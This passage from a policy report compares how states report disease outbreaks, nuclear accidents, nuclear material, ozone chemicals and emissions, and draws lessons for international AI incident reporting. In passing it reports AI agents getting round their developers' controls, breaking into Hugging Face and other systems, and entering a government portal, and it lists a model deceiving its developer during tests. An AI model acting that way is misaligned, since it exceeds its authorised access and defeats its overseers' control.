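| Slowest quarter of notifications | 8 days or more | 8 days or more |

These governments usually reported within days, and poor countries were almost as quick as richer ones. But the study lacked the dates needed to calculate a notification time for 64 of the outbreaks. It also couldn't include outbreaks that governments never reported, so it doesn't show how often governments fail to report.

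Detection accounted for more of the delay than notification did, and it can take much longer in countries with weak health services. In *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its detection was 29 days, though only 16 outbreaks had usable dates. An official declaration typically took about another month. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) also links the persistent problems in most African countries to weak health systems.

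*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* found that delays worldwide fell quickly at first, perhaps partly because of digital surveillance, and then more slowly. It concluded that further gains would depend on slower and more expensive work, such as improving access to medical care and building trust in health systems. Frontier AI developers have far more money than a rural clinic, but OpenAI and Anthropic both took weeks or months to notice some of what their own models had done, and a notification deadline doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice.

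### The 2024 amendments and the countries outside them

Amendments to the health regulations bind every member country that doesn't reject them within ten months. This is much faster than negotiating a new treaty, where each country has to opt in. The latest amendments, which governments adopted in June 2024, took effect on 19 September 2025. According to the WHO, the amended text applies to 182 of the 196 countries. The rest remain under earlier versions.

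The amendments create a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency". They also change "may" to "should" in two places that matter for reporting. Governments now "should" keep the WHO informed about events that are still too uncertain to notify, and the WHO "should" warn other countries when a government refuses help and the risk justifies it.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 (Aboulenein 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). Italy and Israel rejected them too. President Trump had already ordered the United States to leave the WHO, effective January 2026. Some delays are procedural rather than political. Germany's constitution requires a law before the amendments can bind the country (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*), and the bill needed the consent of both chambers.

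A new committee of member countries that oversees how governments carry out the International Health Regulations first met on 31 August 2026. Its draft terms of reference, quoted in *WHO: Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026), describe "collaboration and peer-learning approaches". Peer learning could help a government that lacks laboratories, but it probably won't persuade a government to report an outbreak it is hiding.

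An AI treaty could copy the opt-out rule so that negotiators could update its list of reportable hazards within about a year. But as the American rejection shows, the country with the most frontier developers could opt out of each update.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23am on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff at first suspected a leak from their own plant. But other Scandinavian monitoring stations had high readings too, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials that day whether there had been an accident, and the officials said they knew of none. At about nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences about the accident.

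The Soviet government had kept an earlier accident secret for much longer. In 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* notes that information about Mayak's releases was published only from the early 1990s. The fallout from the explosion landed inside the Soviet Union and set off no alarm in Sweden. The government had much the same habits of secrecy at the time of both accidents, but it admitted the later one within three days and concealed the Mayak explosion for decades. The most obvious difference is that foreigners could detect the later accident.

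Governments responded quickly to the Chernobyl explosion, adopting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months later. It entered into force the following month. The convention requires a country to notify, directly or through the IAEA, other countries that an accident may affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. The country must do this "forthwith", but the convention doesn't specify a number of hours.

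The convention covers any nuclear reactor, plants that make or reprocess fuel, waste sites and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. Nuclear weapons aren't on the list, so reporting an accident with one is voluntary. The duty applies to an accident that releases radioactive material or is likely to, but only if the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no radiation dose at which a release becomes significant, so the country where the accident happened has to make that judgement first, although it has the most to lose from deciding that the release is significant.

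### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In September and October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. No country had announced an accident. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports that the IAEA's emergency centre asked the European networks for their measurements.

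*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* explains that the cloud contained almost no radioactive substances besides ruthenium. This suggested that it came from a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, since a damaged reactor would have released many more. Scientists used weather models to trace the cloud to the southern Urals, where Mayak is. The release was probably the largest accident of its kind at a civilian reprocessing plant. But Russian authorities repeatedly denied that Mayak was responsible, and no country had accepted responsibility when the study appeared.

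The danger to people elsewhere in Europe was very small. *Fate and health implications of the radioactive ultrafine aerosols in the air* estimates that an adult there inhaled a dose of around one microsievert, compared with up to 300,000 in the worst affected area around Chernobyl in the first month. Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia could have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for anyone else and that the convention therefore didn't require a report.

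Outside detection worked, but it didn't produce an admission, and the scientists had no right to enter Mayak. Other countries could still measure the radiation on their own territory and decide whether to protect people, which mattered more to them than an admission. With an AI system, those affected often need to know more than that something has happened. The owners of an exposed server, for example, also need to know how the model got in.

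### Why governments delay and what makes them faster

Reporting promptly can cost a country a lot of money. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. The health regulations ask governments to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but nobody can make them comply. The risk of trade restrictions therefore gives a government a reason to stay quiet, even though one of the four questions counts that risk in favour of notifying.

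Governments also fear blame, and so do the officials below them. At Chernobyl, managers passed on a radiation reading of 3.6 roentgens an hour, the highest their instruments could show. In Wuhan, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. A national government may therefore report late because nobody told it the truth, and a reporting duty that applies only to governments won't fix this. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in 2026, when staff saw agents getting round their controls weeks before the company's leaders understood what it meant.

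Detection by other countries seems to have done the most to shorten delays. If a government expects other countries to find an outbreak within two weeks, hiding it gains two weeks at most and makes the government look worse afterwards. The right to ask adds pressure because a government must then answer, refuse or lie. China answered the WHO within days in 2020. Soviet officials lied when Sweden asked about Chernobyl in 1986, but admitted the accident before the next morning.

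There is less evidence that rewards make governments report sooner, although the lack of them has clearly caused trouble. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Governments are still negotiating a system that would give countries access to vaccines and treatments in return for sharing dangerous pathogens. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they hope to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. For AI, a comparable reward might be early access to software fixes, or expert help for a country whose systems a model has damaged.

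### Is AI more like a pathogen or a missile?

Some people who favour cooperation on AI argued in 2026 that its risks resemble those of a pathogen more than those of a missile, because dangerous AI, like a pathogen, could escape by accident, cross borders without anyone intending it and harm the country it came from. On this view, rival governments should warn each other about dangerous AI for the same selfish reasons they report outbreaks.

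The comparison works well for AI agents that escape their developers' control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it, and they also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. The comparison also explains why a country might want a warning from a rival it doesn't trust. But it is more useful for explaining the reasons to report than for judging whether anyone could tell if a government didn't.

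When a virus reaches another country, local doctors can take samples from the people it makes ill, and a radioactive cloud sets off alarms. Other countries get no such evidence when a developer discovers in its own laboratory that a model can find dangerous software flaws. The closest biological equivalent is an experiment that makes a virus easier to transmit. In 2011 two teams made bird flu easier to transmit between ferrets, and other governments found out largely because the scientists wanted to publish.

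| AI hazard or incident | Could another country detect it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into foreign computers | Often, from the victim's records | The ruthenium cloud, if nobody admits owning the agent |
| An agent copies itself from network to network | Probably, once it has spread | An outbreak |
| A model that anyone can download has a dangerous ability | Yes, by testing its own copy | A virus already circulating |
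| Someone steals a model's weights | Usually only when the thief uses or sells them | A pathogen stolen from a laboratory |
| Testers find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model | No, unless somebody talks | The ferret experiments before publication |
| A model deceives its developer during internal tests | No, unless somebody talks | An accident whose fallout stays inside the country |

Reporting rules like the WHO's would suit the first three rows fairly well, but someone still has to detect the incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its models' break-ins had noticed anything, and the Australian government didn't know about the agent in its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it. Europe could trace the ruthenium because governments had spent decades building networks of monitoring stations, especially after Chernobyl. A similar network for AI might collect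 and compare records of suspicious agents from hosting companies and hospitals in many countries. It would help most with finding out whose agent was responsible, which Hugging Face could not say when it announced that it had been attacked.

Early warning would help most with the hazards in the last two rows, but the record on disease and nuclear accidents gives the least reason to expect that states would report them in time. If a government hid one, no outside alarm would reveal it the way radiation alarms in Sweden revealed Chernobyl. Inspectors or staff who speak up would have to supply the pressure to report that foreign doctors and monitoring stations supply for disease and nuclear accidents.

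### The server flaws and the four questions

The WHO's questions would work well as a test of whether to report the server-software case. The possible impact is serious, and the danger is international because servers everywhere run the same software. Those two answers would be enough to require a notification, even though nobody has been harmed and the developer has kept control of the model. California's law would miss the case because it applies mainly to injuries and loss of control.

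The other parts of the system would help much less. An international body with the WHO's powers could ask the developer's government about the flaws only after hearing of them, and there would be no sick patients or radioactive dust for people to notice. The first hint would probably have to come from an employee or the software's maintainers.

The health regulations would also put that employee at risk, because they require the WHO to share information from unofficial sources and let it keep a source's identity secret only when this is "duly justified". An AI body should instead protect sources unless it has a strong reason not to. It should also ask every government the same question at regular intervals, without waiting for a rumour, because a government that keeps a set of server flaws secret may never give anyone else a reason to ask.

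## Do states file complete declarations? Nuclear material, biology, ozone and climate

Filing a regular declaration is politically easier than sending an emergency warning, because the declaration is due whether or not anything has gone wrong. Other governments can see at once which states haven't filed, but not whether a filed declaration is complete. States have filed figures on nuclear material, biological research, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases for decades, and checks range from thousands of inspections a year to none.

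### Nuclear accounts

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and report changes in it. The books work like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, a tenth of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The difference may only be measurement error. But in a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, so the IAEA also films storage areas, seals containers and compares what one country says it shipped with what another says it received.

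Checking states' nuclear declarations takes a lot of work. In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 satellite images. Nearly every country takes part, and the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025.

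### What Iraq left out

Iraq was a member of the treaty. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and repeatedly found the declared material where it was supposed to be. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the reactor fuel again and found all of it.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and in 1991 they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods used huge electromagnets, a technique American scientists had used in the 1940s and later abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting. A defector and intelligence agencies helped the inspectors work out where to look. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the magnets away from a military base while Iraqi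 soldiers fired over their heads.

Iraq had accounted accurately for the nuclear fuel it declared, but its declarations were badly incomplete. The IAEA already had a legal right to ask for special inspections at undeclared sites, but in practice its inspectors went where governments said the material was and checked it against the declarations.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can sign on top of their existing one. A state that signs it must also describe its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its nuclear fuel research, even if that research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. IAEA member states now say in a resolution that inspections are meant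 to check the "correctness and completeness" of declarations.

Signing the protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had it in force by June 2025. It greatly affects what the IAEA is prepared to conclude about a state. In 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 (41%) of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. All 75 had the protocol in force. For another 61 states with the protocol, the agency drew this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. So even with cameras, seals and satellites, the IAEA found that declarations appeared complete in fewer than half of the 182 states.

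### Iran since the bombing

Inspectors can also lose knowledge they spent years building. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That uranium contained about 264 kg of the isotope used in bombs, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency uses as the benchmark for one weapon.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Since a second war began in February 2026, inspectors have checked only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September. The IAEA said in a 13 November report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20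 years.

Iran once declared the missing uranium, and inspectors once measured it. But inspectors have never been inside Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the IAEA about shortly before the 2025 war. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

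The United States, Britain, France and Germany also accuse Iran of ignoring modified Code 3.1, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. This rule requires a government to declare a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older version let it wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived, when the plant could be almost ready to run. The drafters of an AI declaration would likewise have to choose whether a company should report a large data centre when it orders the chips or when it switches them on.

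A day before the four governments spoke, Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that inspections could fully resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further ones. The objection has some basis, since the coordinates of an enrichment plant would help anyone planning to bomb it. But a government with something to hide would make the same objection, and without inspectors nobody can tell whether it is hiding anything. A public register of the largest data centres and their power supplies could also serve as a target list, so a government that expected a war would have a reason to leave some out.

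### Biological reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Since 1987, its members have exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures. Each government is supposed to report its highest-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past weapons programme by 15 April.

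Somewhat more than 100 of the nearly 190 members (between 55% and 60%) have filed reports in recent years, up from about 40% in the mid-2010s. Only around 40 governments make their reports public, so an independent scientist can read reports from roughly a fifth of the members. A small support unit in Geneva collects the reports but has no mandate to check them.

While the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, it filed reports that omitted the weapons work. Evidence of the programme had already emerged in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign scientists could not investigate at the site until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes involved, defected to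 Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia mentioned it in that year's report.

Counting stocks, as nuclear inspectors do, would not have caught this, because a technician can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial. But a weapons programme may still buy supplies in suspicious quantities. In the 1990s, UN inspectors compared suppliers' sales records with Iraq's account of what it had used. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk, but it denied putting them into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. The inspectors could compare the records only because the Security Council had given them powers that the Biological Weapons Convention does not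 provide.

Governments have twice tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that included declarations and site visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks ended. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. In 2022 members set up a working group that was meant to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It missed that date without agreeing on how to verify compliance, though it came closer to agreement on scientific advice and technical help. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, but no agreed system appears to have followed.

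The lack of a trusted inspector also hurts governments that face accusations. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. The convention's members met in Geneva to discuss the claim but could not agree on a conclusion, and the Security Council then voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation. The United States could point to years of filed reports, but no inspector had ever confirmed them.

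### The gas that should have been disappearing

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments report every year how much of each ozone-destroying chemical their countries produced, imported and exported. Each year's figures are due by 30 September of the following year. Nearly all of the 198 parties, which include the European Union, file every year. The reports go to a small secretariat in Nairobi, which has no inspectors and relies on what governments tell it. Separate panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology.

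One of the banned chemicals was CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and from 2010 the ban covered every country. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades, in slowly shrinking amounts.

Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the US government's atmospheric research agency, and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of the gas in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast after 2012 as in the ten years before. To explain the slowdown, emissions would have to have been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher (give or take 5,000), an increase of roughly a quarter.

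The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the extra gas was coming from the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell together with other industrial gases that the wind carried from eastern Asia. Old foam seemed unlikely to explain so large an increase, and Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again without reporting it.

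Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measuring stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 concentrations jumped whenever polluted air arrived, and used computer models of the weather to work out where that air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

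This explained between 40% and 60% of the global rise. Much of the rest of the world had no station close enough to measure emissions, so nobody knows where the remainder came from. Factories had probably made far more CFC-11 than had reached the air, because foam traps most of the gas. An expert task force under the Protocol estimated production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed some illegal producers, although the amounts it reported seizing were tiny compared with the emissions. Whatever the cause, Montzka and colleagues found in 2021 that global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018, and Park and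 colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before 2013.

Outsiders caught a large omission without entering a factory, and the illegal production stopped within about two years of their publishing the evidence. However, it had probably been going on for about five years by then. Companies breaking Chinese law seem to have been responsible, so the officials who filed China's declaration may not have known it was wrong. A national authority could likewise file an incorrect AI declaration if companies gave it misleading figures.

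### Climate inventories

Countries calculate most of their greenhouse gas emissions instead of measuring them directly. They use common IPCC methods that multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. If power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory shows 24 million tonnes. Governments make similar calculations for cars, cattle, cement works and rubbish dumps.

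Under the Paris Agreement, all parties are supposed to publish a biennial transparency report containing a greenhouse gas inventory and an account of their progress. Teams of experts from other countries then check the report for missing sources and wrong methods, and suggest improvements. But the agreement makes the review non-punitive, and the teams can't carry out surprise inspections.

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Only about 85 of the 195 parties met the deadline, though well over 100 had filed by late 2025. These figures slightly overstate non-compliance, because the poorest countries and small island states may file when they choose. The second round is due on 31 December 2026.

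Reviewers can check a calculation much more easily than the figures used in it. In 2015, China's revised energy statistics showed that it had burned up to 17% more coal in some recent years than it had previously reported. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic in an earlier inventory would have missed the error. Scientists can compare inventories with measurements of the air, as they did with CFC-11, but this is harder for carbon dioxide because forests, soils and oceans also release and absorb large amounts of it.

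The United States had filed an inventory every year for decades under the older climate treaty, but it missed the April 2025 deadline. Government staff had finished the document, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it in May. Everyone could see that the filing was late, and the group was able to get the figures under domestic law even though the government had not met its international duty to report them. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

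### What did the work

| | Nuclear material | Biology | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Stocks and movements of material, and more under the Additional Protocol | Laboratories, biodefence, outbreaks, vaccine factories, past programmes | Production, imports and exports of each chemical | Emissions from all sources, and progress on targets |
| Who checks | Inspectors, with cameras, seals and satellite images | Nobody | No inspectors, but scientists measure the air | Expert reviewers, mostly on paper |
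| Who takes part | 191 states with agreements, 144 with the protocol | 55% to 60% of members file | Nearly all of 198 parties file | About 85 of 195 on time, well over 100 by late 2025 |
| Revealing case | Iraq's secret enrichment | The Soviet weapons programme | CFC-11 from eastern China | China's coal figures |
| How outsiders learned of it | A defector, intelligence and inspectors with special powers | Defectors, then an official admission | Air measurements | The government's own revision |

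The most important evidence of the CFC-11 omission was a physical trace, which could be detected without the consent of the country concerned. Traces helped less in Iraq. Its secret programme used uranium and electricity on a large scale, but nobody put the evidence together until a war had given inspectors the right to go anywhere. Swabs and satellite images have since made such a programme harder to hide, though a state can still shut inspectors out, as Iran has. In the Soviet case, the most important evidence came from people who knew the secret.

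Inspections are very good at confirming what a state has declared. Inspectors can find what is missing from a declaration only if they may visit places the state didn't declare, and states have been slower to accept such visits.

Money and technical help seem to explain much of why some states file and others don't. Since 1991 rich countries have paid billions of dollars into a fund for the Montreal Protocol. The fund covers the cost of switching to safer chemicals and helps pay for an ozone office in most developing countries, so these governments have staff whose job includes preparing the annual figures. Governments can also get grants for climate reports, but a climate inventory covers most of the economy, while an ozone report covers a short list of chemicals. States get much less help with the biological reports. These regimes differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap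 in filing is due to money.

Trade measures probably helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, because its members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. But they did not make declarations complete. China was a member and filed its reports, and the illegal CFC-11 was made and used largely inside the country.

### Which of these AI data could have

Computing power is the best candidate for a physical trace. Scholefield and colleagues quote other researchers' description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it depends on specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. An international office could therefore match shipments with receipts, as the IAEA does. Suppose chip makers report delivering 500,000 advanced chips to a country in a year, while companies there declare 430,000 new ones. The missing 70,000 might be in a warehouse, or a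 dealer might have sold them abroad. The office wouldn't know which, but it would have found the gap without an inspection and could ask the government about the missing chips.

The match would be weaker for chips a country makes for itself, because the supplier and the customer would both answer to the same government. Electricity use could provide a rough second check.

A count of chips also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues propose that monitors first establish whether chips are training new models or only running existing ones. They note that the public has confident estimates of training computation for only some notable models. Declarations would help if everyone defined training computation the same way, but Scholefield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also the later training that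 improves it. A developer that used 4 × 10^25 operations for the first and 2 × 10^25 for the second could honestly report either 4 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^25, which is 50% more. Climate negotiators spent years agreeing on common methods for similar reasons, and an AI panel would need its own before it could add up the figures declared to it.

The other figures that a panel would want leave fainter traces.

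| AI figure | Evidence outside the company | How someone could check it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, buildings, electricity use | Match suppliers' records with declarations, then inspect | Nuclear material |
| Test results, released model | The model itself | Repeat the test | Measuring the air for CFC-11 |
| Test results, unreleased model | None | Give an outside tester access | Biological reports |
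| Incident counts | Victims' records, for some incidents | Compare them with the company's count | Between ozone and biology |
| Share of research done by AI | Almost none | Read internal records and interview staff | Biological reports |

A developer's test results for an unreleased model are as hard to confirm as a Soviet laboratory report, but as soon as the model goes on sale, hundreds of researchers can run the same tests. A developer that expects this has a good reason to report honestly before release. This check fails for models that never go on sale and for abilities that the developer blocks in the public version.

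The share of research done by AI would be the hardest figure to check. Without inside access like METR had at Anthropic, a national figure would depend on companies' own descriptions of their work. California has proposed counting the computing power that a company uses for automated AI development. This would cover only part of the figure, but an inspector could at least compare the reported computing power with the company's chips.

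AI declarations would have to be checked much faster than declarations under the older regimes. Scientists needed about five years to notice and publish the rise in CFC-11, and the delay did limited harm because the ozone layer recovers over decades. Discovering after five years that an AI figure was wrong would be of little practical use. Declarations would have to come every few months, and the office receiving them would have to match them with suppliers' records within weeks.

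Frontier developers can easily afford to report, so money would do little to persuade them. Funding could do more in countries that have a growing number of data centres and nobody in government who understands them. An international fund could pay ten officials to collect those countries' figures, much as ozone officers do.

Trade restrictions could put stronger pressure on countries to file declarations. Countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them could sell only to countries that file, which would give most importers a clear reason to do so. This would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its effect on China would weaken as China learns to make newer generations of chips itself.
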